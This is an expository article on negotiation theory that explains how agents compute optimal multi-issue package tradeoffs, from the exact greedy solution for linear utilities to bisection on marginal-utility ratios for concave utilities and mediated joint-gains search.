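# Computing optimal multi-issue tradeoffs when agents' utilities are nonlinear

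## The tradeoff problem in a package deal and its exact solution for linear utilities

In a multi-issue negotiation, the parties have several matters to settle, as when a buyer and a supplier must agree on price, delivery date and warranty. The parties rarely give these issues the same relative importance, so each can make concessions that matter little to it and help the other side a lot. Negotiation researchers call such an exchange a tradeoff, or logrolling. The subject has roots in economics, where Thomas Schelling noted in 1956 that the outcome of a negotiation depends on the procedure the parties follow. Computer scientists took it up later, because a program that bargains on someone's behalf needs an explicit method for choosing its next offer.

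Finding the best tradeoff is an optimisation problem whose difficulty depends on the agents' utilities, which measure how much each agent values an outcome. Utilities are linear when equal slices of an issue each add the same amount of utility. For linear utilities, *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) gives a short exact calculation for two agents who bargain against a deadline. It also states that agents with nonlinear utilities can only approximate the best tradeoff, so their deals may be wasteful.

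### Issues, packages and Pareto optimality

Suppose two agents, workshops a and b, have to divide a week on a machine they own jointly and a load of timber they bought together. The machine time and the timber are the two issues. Both are divisible, since any split is possible. An issue is indivisible if the agents can only choose among fixed options, as when one of them must take the whole. A package is a proposal that settles every issue at once. Agent a's share of issue $c$ is $x_c$, a fraction between 0 and 1, and b's share is $1 - x_c$.

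The machine week (issue 1) is worth 1 to workshop a and the timber (issue 2) is worth 2. For b it is the other way round: 2 for the machine, 1 for the timber. (The numbers come from an example by Fatima and colleagues; the workshops are only there to make it concrete.) An agent's cumulative utility is its total from the package. With $m$ issues and weights $k^a_c$ and $k^b_c$ for what the whole of issue $c$ is worth to each agent, the totals are

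$$U_a = \sum_{c=1}^{m} k^a_c\, x_c, \qquad U_b = \sum_{c=1}^{m} k^b_c\,(1 - x_c).$$

If the workshops halve everything, each gets a utility of 1.5. If b takes the machine and a takes the timber, each gets 2. Both prefer the second package, so the first is wasteful. A package is Pareto optimal when no other package makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. The utility pairs of all such packages form the efficient frontier.

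In this example, the frontier starts where a has everything, at utilities (3, 0), with a's utility written first. Giving b the machine week lowers a's utility by 1 and raises b's by 2, so the frontier runs in a straight line to (2, 2). After that, a has only timber left to give, which lowers its utility by 2 and raises b's by 1, so a second straight line runs to (0, 3). Halving everything gives (1.5, 1.5), well inside the frontier. Social welfare, the sum of the two utilities, is 4 at the corner (2, 2) and 3 at either end. Both ends are still Pareto optimal, because Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't require fairness.

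Fatima and colleagues chose a weighted sum because it is the most common form in the theory of decisions with several objectives and because it keeps the tradeoff computable. This form is still in use. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes additive utility as a commonly used model. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models play a hiring manager and a job candidate who bargain over issues such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each side's payoff is a sum over the issues, with no terms linking them.

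An additive, or separable, utility is a sum of one function per issue, but it need not be linear, because each of those functions may be curved. For example, the first day on the machine may be worth more than the fifth. In the 2006 model, the function for each issue is the share times a constant, so the utility is linear as well as additive. Economists call such issues perfect substitutes, because an agent cares only about the weighted total of its shares and will swap one issue for another at a fixed rate.

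### Alternating offers, the deadline and backward induction

Which point of the frontier the agents reach depends on the bargaining rules. The usual rules are alternating offers, which *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analysed for two players dividing a pie of size 1. One agent proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or rejects and makes a proposal of its own. Fatima and colleagues add a deadline of $n$ rounds, after which both agents get nothing. Before the deadline, the value of everything being divided is multiplied each round by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, so a pie of size 1 in round 1 has shrunk to $\delta^{t-1}$ by round $t$. This discounting represents perishable goods or inflation.

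Agents who know all of this can work out what to offer by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first. With a single issue, a refusal in round $n$ leaves both sides with nothing, so the last proposer takes the whole pie and the other agent accepts. If $n = 2$, the agent that responds in round 1 can refuse and take all of round 2's pie, which is worth δ, so it accepts δ but nothing less. The first proposer therefore offers exactly δ and keeps 1 − δ, and the game ends in round 1.

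In equilibrium, the responder must accept an offer of exactly δ, even though it gains nothing by doing so. Osborne (2018) explains why in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining theory. If the responder accepted only offers above δ, the proposer would want to offer the smallest amount above δ. No such amount exists, so the proposer would have no best offer. The two strategies could then not be an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by deviating alone.

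With a longer deadline the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of

$$1 - \delta + \delta^2 - \dots + (-\delta)^{n-1}.$$

For δ = 0.5, that is 0.5 with two rounds, 0.75 with three and 0.625 with four, and it approaches two thirds as the number of rounds increases. An odd number of rounds favours the first proposer because that agent also makes the last offer.

The responder's fallback utility is what it could get by rejecting the current offer and making its own best offer in the next round. In the two-round case above, it is δ. The responder rejects any offer worth less to it than this, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. The fallback utility therefore fully determines the offer when there is one divisible issue, but not when there are several.

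### Three procedures, and the choice that only one of them opens up

Two agents can bargain over several issues in three ways. In a package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the other agent accepts or rejects it as a whole. In separate negotiations, which Fatima and colleagues call the simultaneous procedure, the agents settle the issues in parallel, each independently of the others. They may also sort the issues into groups and bargain over each group as a smaller package. In sequential negotiation, they negotiate the issues or groups one after another, so the later ones lose value before the agents reach them.

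In the workshop example with two rounds and δ = 0.5, a proposes first. If b rejects a's package, b takes everything in round 2, when the machine week and the timber have fallen to half their value, so its fallback utility is 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. Many packages give b exactly 1.5. If a gives up half of each issue, it loses 1.5, and if it gives up all the timber and a quarter of the machine week, it loses 2.25. Giving up three quarters of the machine week and no timber loses it only 0.75, so a proposes that package and ends with 2.25. If the two had bargained over the machine and timber separately, they would have split each issue equally, and a would have had 1.5, while b would still have had 1.5.

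The choice among packages that satisfy b equally well is the tradeoff problem:

$$\text{maximise } U_a(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_b(x) \ge F_b, \qquad 0 \le x_c \le 1 \text{ for every issue } c,$$

where $F_b$ is b's fallback utility. Nothing in this statement requires the utilities to be linear. With linear utilities and in round $t$, it reads

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{c=1}^{m} k^a_c\, x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^{t-1}\sum_{c=1}^{m} k^b_c\,(1 - x_c) \ge F_b, \qquad 0 \le x_c \le 1.$$

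As long as all weights are positive, a gives b exactly its fallback and no more, and Fatima and colleagues accordingly write the constraint as an equation. They also count shares as amounts of a shrinking pie where the formula above counts fractions of whatever is left. (Their printed version lets an amount run up to 1 in every round; it should stop at the current size of the pie.)

When b is the proposer, the roles are reversed. In equilibrium, the proposer takes everything in round $n$. In each earlier round, the proposer solves its tradeoff problem and offers the resulting package, and the responder accepts any package worth at least its fallback. The agents agree in round 1, but they still have to solve the later rounds because each round's fallback is computed from the next round's solution.

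### The greedy rule

Linear utilities make the tradeoff problem easy because the terms of exchange on each issue are fixed. If a gives up a little of issue $c$, it loses $k^a_c$ per unit handed over and b gains $k^b_c$. The ratio

$$r_c = \frac{k^a_c}{k^b_c}$$

is therefore what a loses for each unit of utility that b gains through issue $c$, and it is the same for the first slice of the issue as for the last. An earlier paper had already used a ratio of this kind: Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004), in *Optimal Negotiation of Multiple Issues in Incomplete Information Settings*, called it the agents' "comparative interest" in an issue.

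Agent a starts from the package in which it keeps everything. It ranks the issues by the ratio $r_c$ and gives them to b in order, lowest first, until b has its fallback utility. Agent a usually has to split the last of these issues. The issues before it in the ranking go to b whole and those after it stay with a, so the solution never splits more than one issue. For the workshops, the ratios are 0.5 for the machine and 2 for the timber, which is why a gave up machine time and kept all its wood.

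This is the greedy solution of the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a knapsack of limited capacity with divisible materials of different values and weights to maximize total value. The solution is to pack the materials in decreasing order of value per unit of weight. Here the knapsack holds what a keeps, and each issue c has value $k^a_c$ and weight $k^b_c$. In round 1 the capacity is the sum of the weights $k^b_c$ minus b's fallback utility, which is the most utility a can withhold from b without making b refuse.

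Greedy rules often fail, since a choice that looks best at one step can spoil the later ones. This one is exact, and an exchange argument shows why. Martello and Toth (1990), in *0-1 Knapsack problem*, give the proof for the knapsack, where the rule goes back to George Dantzig in 1957. In terms of negotiation it runs as follows. Take any package that gives b its fallback but departs from the ranking. Then there are two issues, $i$ and $j$, with $r_i > r_j$, such that b holds some of $i$ while a still holds some of $j$. Let a take back a small amount $\varepsilon / k^b_i$ of issue $i$ and hand over $\varepsilon / k^b_j$ of issue $j$. Agent b loses ε on the first and gains ε on the second, so it is as well off as before. Agent a's utility changes by

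$$\varepsilon\,\frac{k^a_i}{k^b_i} - \varepsilon\,\frac{k^a_j}{k^b_j} = \varepsilon\,(r_i - r_j) > 0.$$

The package was therefore not the best one for a. Only a package that follows the ranking allows no such swap, and the greedy rule constructs that package. The argument depends on linearity in one place, where it requires that the swap improve the package for a at the same rate wherever in the issue the slices come from.

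Fatima and colleagues prove that the outcome is Pareto optimal. Agent a has already chosen its best package among those that give b at least its fallback, so any package better for a would give b less than that. Nor can a package be better for b and equally good for a. If one existed, a could take back a small part of any issue b holds, leave b with at least its fallback, and end up better off than with its supposed best package, which is a contradiction. This last step needs an exact maximum, because if a had only come close to the best package, both agents might be able to do better.

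When two issues have the same ratio, the best package is not unique. Fatima and colleagues give an example with weights (1, 2) for a and (2, 4) for b, again with δ = 0.5 and two rounds. Agent a can keep all of issue 1 and a quarter of issue 2, or none of issue 1 and three quarters of issue 2. Either way, a gets 1.5 and b gets 3. With linear utilities, the choice between such tied packages changes how the issues are divided but not either agent's utility.

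### How long the calculation takes

Computing the opening offer for $m$ issues and $n$ rounds takes O($mn$) time. In the last round the proposer takes everything, which requires one entry per issue. Each of the $n - 1$ earlier rounds requires one run of the greedy rule, so the bound depends on the claim that one run takes time proportional to $m$.

Sorting $m$ ratios takes longer than that, on the order of $m \log m$ steps. Martello and Toth describe a method, published by Balas and Zemel in 1980, that avoids sorting. The proposer only needs to find the one issue it has to split. It finds the median ratio, which takes linear time, and adds up what b would get from all the issues below it. The total shows on which side of the median the split issue lies, so the proposer can drop the other half from the search. Each pass handles at most half as many issues as the one before, so the number handled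 over all passes is at most $m + m/2 + m/4 + \dots$, which stays below $2m$. In practice an agent could just as well sort once at the start, since discounting affects both agents' valuations of an issue alike and the ranking stays the same from round to round.

A three-round version of the workshop example illustrates the calculation. Agent a proposes in rounds 1 and 3, and agent b proposes in round 2, with δ = 0.5 as before.

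- Round 3: everything has shrunk to a quarter of its value. Agent a takes it all and gets 0.25 × (1 + 2) = 0.75, so 0.75 is its fallback utility in round 2.
- Round 2: everything is at half its value. Agent b must give a 0.75 and does so in timber, which matters less to b. Three quarters of the timber suffices. Agent b keeps the rest and the whole machine week, and gets 0.125 + 1 = 1.125.
- Round 1: agent a must give b 1.125 and does so in machine time. It hands over 0.5625 of the week, keeps everything else, and gets 0.4375 + 2 = 2.4375.

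Under separate negotiations over three rounds, agent a would get three quarters of each issue, for utilities of 2.25 for a and 0.75 for b. Both agents do better under the package deal, and b gains more than a. With two rounds, the first proposer got the whole gain because b's fallback was to take everything, which involves no tradeoff. With three rounds, b makes a tradeoff of its own in round 2 and can hold out for the gain from it. Fatima and colleagues state the general result that, for a given first proposer, neither agent does worse under the package deal than under either of the other two procedures, however those procedures group the issues.

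### What settling one issue apart can cost

Fatima and colleagues prove that separate negotiations can be wasteful using an example with three issues, two rounds and δ = 0.5, in which agent a proposes first. Agent a's weights for the issues are 1, 2 and 3, and agent b's are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the agents rank the issues in opposite order, and b values issue 1 more than the other two combined.

In the package deal, agent b's fallback utility is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.875. The ratios are 1, 4 and 12, so agent a concedes issue 1 first, because its ratio is the lowest. Giving b 0.875 of that issue is enough to match b's fallback utility, so a keeps an eighth of issue 1 and all of the other two.

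Suppose the agents bargain over issues 1 and 2 as one package and over issue 3 separately. In the package, b's fallback is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and b gets three quarters of issue 1. Issue 3 has no other issue to trade against, so the single-issue result applies and each agent gets half.

| | a's weight | b's weight | Ratio | a's share in the package deal | a's share with issue 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
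| Issue 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Issue 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Issue 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **a's utility** | | | | **5.125** | **3.75** |
| **b's utility** | | | | **0.875** | **0.875** |

Agent b ends with 0.875 either way, and agent a loses 1.375. The loss comes entirely from half of issue 3, a share worth 1.5 to a and 0.125 to b. In the package deal, a gets that share in exchange for an eighth of issue 1, which is worth 0.125 to a. If the agents negotiated all three issues separately, they would split each one evenly, and a's utility would fall further, to 3, with b's still at 0.875. Each separate negotiation is efficient on its own, so the loss can't be detected by examining any one of them.

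### What the exact solution needs besides linear utilities

The exact solution for linear utilities requires the issues to be divisible. *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) keeps the weighted sum but requires each issue to go whole to one agent. In its example, agent a's weights for the two issues are 3 and 1, and agent b's are 1 and 5. With two rounds and δ = 0.5, b's fallback utility is 3, so a has to give b the whole of issue 2. Agent a ends with 3 and b with 5. If a could divide issue 2, it would give b three fifths of it and end with 3.4. With many indivisible issues, a has to search for the combination that meets b's fallback while giving up the least of its own utility. This is the 0-1 knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even though the utilities are linear, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially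 with the number of issues.

The solution also assumes that each agent knows the other's weights. Fatima and colleagues relax this assumption by letting an agent know only $s$ possible lists of the other's weights and the probability of each. The agent solves the tradeoff problem once for each list, multiplies its utility from each resulting offer by the probability that the other agent accepts, and makes the offer with the highest product. If the other agent refuses, the first agent rules out the list it used for that offer. The agents agree by round $2s - 1$ or the deadline, whichever is earlier.

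In their example b proposes first and has weights 5 and 1, while a's weights are (1, 2) with probability 0.9 and (5, 1) with probability 0.1. There are two rounds and δ is 0.5. An offer designed for a's more likely weights gives b 5.25 if a accepts, or 4.725 on average. A safe offer that a would accept in either case gives b only 3, so b makes the riskier one. One time in ten a refuses, takes everything in round 2 and gets 3, and b gets nothing. The safe offer would have given each of them 3. Each tradeoff in this procedure is still an exact optimum, and Fatima and colleagues also count the outcome as Pareto optimal under uncertainty. That can hold only among the packages still available in the round of agreement, since delay destroys value.

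### Interdependent issues that stay linear

So far the value of a share in one issue has been independent of how the agents settle the others. Issues are interdependent when this fails: timber is worth more to a workshop that has the machine to cut it. One might expect interdependence to put an end to linear utilities, and often it does. The form in which Fatima and colleagues model it is an exception. In their version an agent's utility from issue $c$ is

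$$k_c x_c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \chi_j\,(x_c - x_j),$$

where $x_c$ is the agent's own share and the constants $\chi_j$ may be positive or negative. With a positive $\chi_j$, the agent enjoys issue $c$ more, the further its share of $c$ exceeds its share of $j$. Adding up over all issues and collecting the terms in each $x_c$ gives

$$\sum_{c=1}^{m} \bar{k}_c\, x_c \quad \text{with} \quad \bar{k}_c = k_c + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\chi_j - m\,\chi_c,$$

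which is a weighted sum like the one before, with adjusted weights. For two issues with weights 1 and 2, $\chi_1 = 0.5$ and $\chi_2 = 0$, the new weights are 0.5 and 2.5. Interdependence alone, then, does not make a utility nonlinear. What matters is the form it takes: differences between shares cancel into a weighted sum, and a term that multiplies one share by another would not.

The adjusted weights can be negative. If $\chi_1$ in the same example rises to 1.5, the weight of issue 1 becomes −0.5 and the agent would rather not have it. Fatima and colleagues rely on the greedy rule working for negative weights too, citing the knapsack literature. It does, but only after some preparation that Martello and Toth describe. An issue that a dislikes and b wants goes to b at once. An issue that a wants and b dislikes stays with a. If both dislike an issue, the agents can treat relief from it as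 the good they are dividing. An agent that skipped this step and ranked issues by the raw ratio would make mistakes, because an issue that a values and b dislikes has a negative ratio and would be among the first given away. Fatima and colleagues also keep the rule that the proposer in the last round takes everything, but a proposer with negative weights does not want everything. It has to solve a tradeoff problem in which the other agent's fallback is zero. With these corrections, the problem is still linear and an exact solution is still quick to find.

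### The claim about nonlinear utilities

Fatima and colleagues say what they expect for nonlinear utilities in a footnote to the definition of cumulative utility (footnote 4) and in a closing discussion (section 6.4). In the footnote, they say that any form other than the additive one makes the utility nonlinear and turns the tradeoff into a global optimisation problem, in which the agent has to find the best package overall, not just one that is better than its neighbours. They write that "such nonlinear optimization problems can only be solved using approximation methods" because of their computational complexity. They add that these methods are not general, because they depend on how the utilities are defined, and give this difficulty as their reason for choosing the additive form.

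Section 6.4 considers how each of their results would change if utilities were nonlinear. The time of agreement would stay the same, because it depends on what the agents know about each other and not on the shape of their utilities. The time to compute an offer would change with the cost of solving the tradeoff problem, which they represent with a placeholder. The conditions under which the outcome is unique might no longer hold. They also write that "the package deal outcome for nonlinear utilities may not be Pareto optimal", and the only reason they give is the one from the footnote, that agents can solve the linear problem exactly but the nonlinear one only approximately.

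## Nonlinear utilities that are still easy: diminishing returns

The warning by Fatima and colleagues applies to every utility that is not a weighted sum, but some nonlinear utilities are much easier to handle than others, so the first thing to check is how each agent's utility curves. If both agents have diminishing returns, meaning each further slice of an issue adds less utility than the one before, the tradeoff problem is still easy to solve with a rule close to the greedy ranking.

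### Curvature and the kind of deal

A utility $f$ is concave if, for any two packages $x$ and $y$ and any θ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\theta x + (1-\theta) y) \;\ge\; \theta f(x) + (1-\theta) f(y).$$

A utility is concave if a mixture of two packages is worth at least the same mixture of their utilities. Concavity is the precise form of diminishing returns. A convex utility satisfies the reverse inequality and represents increasing returns, and a linear utility satisfies both. A workshop that needs the machine for two days of urgent orders and fills the rest of the week with odd jobs has diminishing returns. If its only job took the full week, it would have increasing returns, because half the week would be worth little to it. A separable utility is concave if the function for every issue is concave, so an agent can check the issues one at a time.

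Suppose two agents value two issues equally and both have the same utility function for each. They can split both issues in half, or each can take one whole issue.

| Utility per issue | Each agent's utility from halving | Each agent's utility from taking one issue whole | Loss from giving up the first tenth of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.05 |
| x (linear) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
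| x² (convex) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 |

The agents should share everything if their utilities are √x and nothing if they are x². The last column relates to how willing they are to concede. Vetschera (2006) notes in *Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes* that a negotiator loses more by moving away from its best value on an issue when its utility is convex than when it is concave. Researchers have often argued that convex utilities therefore make agreement harder to reach.

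An agent shouldn't take diminishing returns for granted, although economists usually assume them. Dias and Vetschera's *Multiple local optima in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* cites considerable evidence that real negotiators do not always have concave utilities.

### Why a local optimum is enough

When both utilities are concave, the packages that b would accept form a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. If two packages each give b at least its fallback utility $F_b$, then by concavity any mixture of them does too. This depends on writing the constraint as "at least $F_b$", because the packages that give b exactly $F_b$ usually form a curved surface, which is not convex.

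Suppose agent a has found a local optimum $x$, meaning that no nearby acceptable package is better for a, but some distant acceptable package $y$ is. Agent a can mix a little of $y$ into $x$. The mixture is close to $x$, acceptable to b, and, by concavity, better for a than $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is a local optimum. Every local optimum is therefore global, so a search that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck at a suboptimal package.

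This is a convex optimisation problem. If the agent can calculate its utilities and their slopes, standard algorithms such as the ellipsoid method and interior-point methods can solve it to any chosen precision, in time that grows polynomially with the number of issues and the number of correct digits.

For concave utilities, the claim that nonlinear tradeoffs can only be approximated is true in a rather weak sense. The best shares are often irrational numbers, so a program has to round them, but it can make the error arbitrarily small with little extra computation. If a's utility is strictly concave (the inequality above is strict whenever $x$ and $y$ differ), a has only one best package, because if two packages tied for best, their midpoint would be acceptable to b and better for a than either. Strict concavity therefore rules out the ties that can occur in the linear case, although Fatima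 and colleagues also suspected that the outcome might no longer be unique.

The absence of misleading local optima also helps negotiators who make small concessions without calculating anything. Dias and Vetschera study a buyer and a seller who haggle over a price in the Zeuthen-Hicks model, where the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession and each concession raises the product of the two utilities. If both utilities are concave, the logarithm of that product is a sum of two concave functions, so the product has no second, lower peak where the haggling could end. In an example with such a second peak, the seller opens at 1 and the buyer at 0.45, they move to 0.54 and 0.47, and they eventually settle at 0.50, although the product is higher at another price. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary, since Dias and Vetschera show that some convex utilities, including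 powers such as x², also produce a single peak. However, their proofs cover only one issue, and with two issues x² can already produce more than one peak.

### Equal ratios of marginal utilities

For separable concave utilities, an agent can find the best package without a general-purpose algorithm. Let $u_c(x_c)$ be a's utility from its share of issue $c$, and $v_c(1-x_c)$ b's utility from the rest. The marginal utilities $u_c'$ and $v_c'$ are the slopes of these functions, that is, the utility an agent gains per unit of a small extra slice. They take the place of the weights in the ratio that the greedy rule ranks:

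$$r_c(x_c) = \frac{u_c'(x_c)}{v_c'(1 - x_c)}.$$

With diminishing returns, this ratio rises as a gives up more of the issue, because each further slice is worth more to a and less to b than the one before.

By the exchange argument behind the greedy rule, now applied to small slices, a could still improve any package in which two divided issues have different ratios. At the best package there is therefore a number λ such that

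- every divided issue has $r_c(x_c) = \lambda$;
- every issue that a keeps whole has $r_c(1) \ge \lambda$;
- every issue that a gives up whole has $r_c(0) \le \lambda$.

The greedy ranking is the special case in which the ratios are constant. Unless two issues have the same ratio, at most one can have a ratio equal to λ, so the linear solution splits at most one issue.

Agent a can find λ by bisection. It starts with a range that contains λ and tries the midpoint. For each issue, it finds the share at which the ratio equals the trial value, keeping the whole issue if the ratio is always higher and giving it up if the ratio is always lower. It then adds up b's utility. Agent a gives away more when λ is larger, so if b gets less than its fallback, the next trial must be higher. Otherwise it must be lower. Each trial halves the range, so ten trials narrow it about a thousandfold.

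Suppose the two workshops keep their weights but have diminishing returns:

$$U_a = \sqrt{x_1} + 2\sqrt{x_2}, \qquad U_b = 2\sqrt{1-x_1} + \sqrt{1-x_2}.$$

The ratios are

$$r_1 = \frac{\sqrt{1-x_1}}{2\sqrt{x_1}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{2\sqrt{1-x_2}}{\sqrt{x_2}},$$

and setting both equal to λ gives

$$x_1 = \frac{1}{1+4\lambda^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{4}{4+\lambda^2}.$$

At λ = 1, agent a has a fifth of the machine week and four fifths of the timber.

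| Package | a's share of the machine | a's share of the timber | Each agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios, λ = 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2.236 |
| Everything halved | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.121 |
| Whole-issue swap | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With diminishing returns, the whole-issue swap is worse for both agents than splitting every issue in half, even though it was the fairest point on the frontier when utilities were linear.

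In a negotiation, λ depends on b's fallback, which is again 1.5 with two rounds and δ = 0.5. Setting λ = 0 means no trade, and setting λ = 1 gives b 2.236, more than this fallback, so the search starts between 0 and 1.

| Trial λ | a's share of the machine | a's share of the timber | b's utility | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 1.657 | lower |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.985 | 1.018 | higher |
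| 0.375 | 0.640 | 0.966 | 1.384 | higher |
| 0.4375 | 0.566 | 0.954 | 1.531 | lower |

The trials converge on λ ≈ 0.424, where a keeps 58% of the machine week and 96% of the timber and gets a utility of 2.720. If a had followed the linear ranking and conceded only machine time to b, it would have got 2.661. λ is also the rate at which a loses utility as b gains it, so raising b's utility by another 0.01 would lower a's by about 0.0042.

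The agents split every issue here because the slope of √x is infinite at zero, so each agent wants at least some of every issue. Diminishing returns do not always have this effect. Suppose the weights stay the same but $x - x^2/4$, whose slope only falls from 1 to ½, replaces √x. As agent a hands over the machine, its ratio rises from 0.25 to 1, while the ratio for the timber starts at 1 and rises to 4. Agent a should therefore give up the entire machine week before any timber, just as in the linear case. Agents split several issues only when their utilities curve strongly compared with the difference in their weights.

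The same condition has a geometric form that also covers concave utilities with interdependent issues, such as $\sqrt{x_1 x_2}$. An agent's gradient at a package is the direction of change that raises its utility fastest. Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations Based on Multi-criteria Decision Making*, use an earlier result that a package inside the feasible set is efficient when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With separable utilities, the gradients have components $u_c'$ and $-v_c'$, so they are opposed exactly when all the ratios are equal. On the boundary, where an agent holds some issue whole, it is enough that some weighted sum of the gradients points straight out of the feasible set. (The printed formula has a sign error and makes it point inward.)

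### How two agents' curvatures shape the frontier

In practice, negotiators often choose between splitting the difference on each issue and trading whole issues. *The Judgment Policies of Negotiators and the Structure of Negotiation Problems* (Mumpower, 1991) analyses when each strategy works. *A Behavioral Simulation Model of Single and Iterative Negotiations* (Darling and Richardson) describes Mumpower's method from a working version of that paper. Each issue ranges between the parties' opening positions, with some compromise points in between. Mumpower gave two hypothetical negotiators weights for the issues and linear or curved utility functions within each issue, then calculated and plotted both payoffs for every possible settlement. The outer edge of the plotted points is the efficient frontier.

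Neves and Nakhai (2016), in *Negotiation Strategies under Sigmoid Preferences*, list the six pairings that Mumpower examined: two linear negotiators, two concave, two convex, and the three mixed pairs. They report that a compromise can be optimal when the frontier is concave (bulging outward), but not when it is irregular and non-concave. They extend the analysis to S-shaped preferences, which combine increasing and diminishing returns.

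If both agents have utility √x for each of the two equally valued issues from before, the Pareto optimal packages give agent a the same share $s$ of each issue. The utilities are then $2\sqrt{s}$ and $2\sqrt{1-s}$, and their squares add up to 4, so the frontier is a quarter circle. If both agents' utilities are concave, the frontier never bends inward, because a weighted average of two packages gives each agent at least the same weighted average of its utilities for those packages.

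With x² the frontier has a sharp corner at (1, 1), where each agent has one whole issue. If a also takes a share $s$ of b's issue, the utilities become $1 + s^2$ and $(1-s)^2$. These pairs form a curve from (1, 1) to (2, 0) that lies below the straight line between those points, and the agents could reach the line only by drawing lots. The other half of the frontier is the mirror image of this curve.

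Mumpower found that some settlements are efficient, maximise total utility and minimise inequality all at once. Depending on the problem, negotiators can reach such a settlement only by compromise, only by trading whole issues ("horsetrading"), by either strategy or by neither. In the examples here with two equally valued issues, square-root utilities (√x) require compromise, squared utilities (x²) require a trade, and linear utilities allow either. With the workshops' unequal weights and square-root utilities, neither strategy works, because the best equal outcome is the split into fifths.

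The best kind of deal is harder to predict when one agent's utility is concave and the other's is convex. Suppose there are two issues, and on each one a's utility is the square root of its share while b's is the square of its share. Halving both issues gives a 1.41 and b 0.5, but a would get 1.54 by keeping one issue whole and 29% of the other, with b still at 0.5. Taking one issue each gives both agents 1, but a would get 1.08 by taking 29% of each issue, with b still at 1. Whether it is better to split both issues or give one away whole therefore depends on b's fallback.

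Negotiators rarely know the shape of the frontier, and Mumpower suggests that they may use simple tactics instead, such as conceding on the issue where they lose the least utility. Such a negotiator considers only the numerator of the ratio $r_c$ and ignores what the other side gains. This is good enough in many common problems. In the simulation by Darling and Richardson, two parties start from their own best packages and take turns conceding a tenth of an issue. If the workshops with square-root utilities follow this rule, each makes eight of its ten concessions on the issue it values less, and they meet at the split into fifths, which is the best equal outcome.

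With two equally valued issues and a utility of x² on each, the result of the same tactic depends on luck. An agent's first concession loses it the same amount of utility on either issue, and after that it loses less by continuing to concede on the issue it started with. If the agents happen to start on different issues, each ends up with one whole issue and a utility of 1. If they start on the same issue, they meet in the middle of it, then in the middle of the other, and each gets a utility of 0.5.

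### Joint gains without full disclosure

The calculation of λ requires both agents' marginal utilities, which negotiators may not want to reveal to each other. A mediator can get by with less. Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen (1999), in *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model*, present a procedure for two parties and continuous issues in which the parties answer fairly simple questions and never have to specify their whole utility functions. Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, extend the approach to more parties. For two parties, a round goes as follows:

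1. The mediator puts a tentative package on the table and asks each party privately in which direction it would most like to change it. The answer is the party's gradient, without its length.
2. The mediator adds the two directions, each scaled to length 1, to get a direction halfway between them.
3. Each party names the package it likes best along that direction, and the mediator moves to a package that both prefer to the current one. With concave utilities the nearer of the two choices will do, because each party's utility rises along the line until it reaches its peak.
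4. The round repeats until the two directions are exactly opposed and add up to zero.

*Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification*, a slide about the Joint Gains software, shows how the parties can answer without any mathematics. They repeatedly compare two alternatives to indicate both their preferred direction and their preferred package along the joint direction.

Suppose the workshops with square-root utilities start by splitting everything in half. Agent a's preferred direction is (0.45, 0.89), mostly towards more timber. Agent b's, also expressed in terms of a's shares, is (−0.89, −0.45), mostly towards less machine time for a. The sum is (−0.45, 0.45), so a should trade machine time for an equal share of timber. Both agents' favourite point on this line is the split into fifths, with one fifth of the machine time and four fifths of the timber going to a. Their preferred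 directions are exactly opposed there, so the mediator has found the λ = 1 package in one round. Less symmetrical cases take more rounds.

A short step in the halfway direction benefits both parties unless their directions are exactly opposed. If the angle between the directions is φ, each party's utility initially rises in proportion to 1 + cos φ, which is positive for any angle below 180 degrees. Vo and Padgham doubt that the halfway direction is safe when the angle is more than 90 degrees, but in the workshop example it was 143 degrees and both agents gained. The gain does shrink as the angle approaches 180 degrees, and a long step can overshoot the region where both parties gain.

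The halfway direction fails when it leads out of the feasible set, for example by giving an agent more than the whole of an issue. Vo and Padgham then hold one party's utility constant and improve the other's, which amounts to solving the tradeoff problem in small steps. They choose whose utility to improve based on how the gains have been distributed so far.

Their method assumes smooth, concave utilities and a closed, convex feasible set. They state that if the sequence of packages stays bounded, it converges to a weakly Pareto optimal package, one that no other package beats for both parties at once. The result depends on the starting package. If the first package is one party's favourite, it is already Pareto optimal and the other party gains nothing. The parties must also report their directions honestly, but Vo and Padgham's theorems on truth-telling cover only issues with a finite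 set of options.

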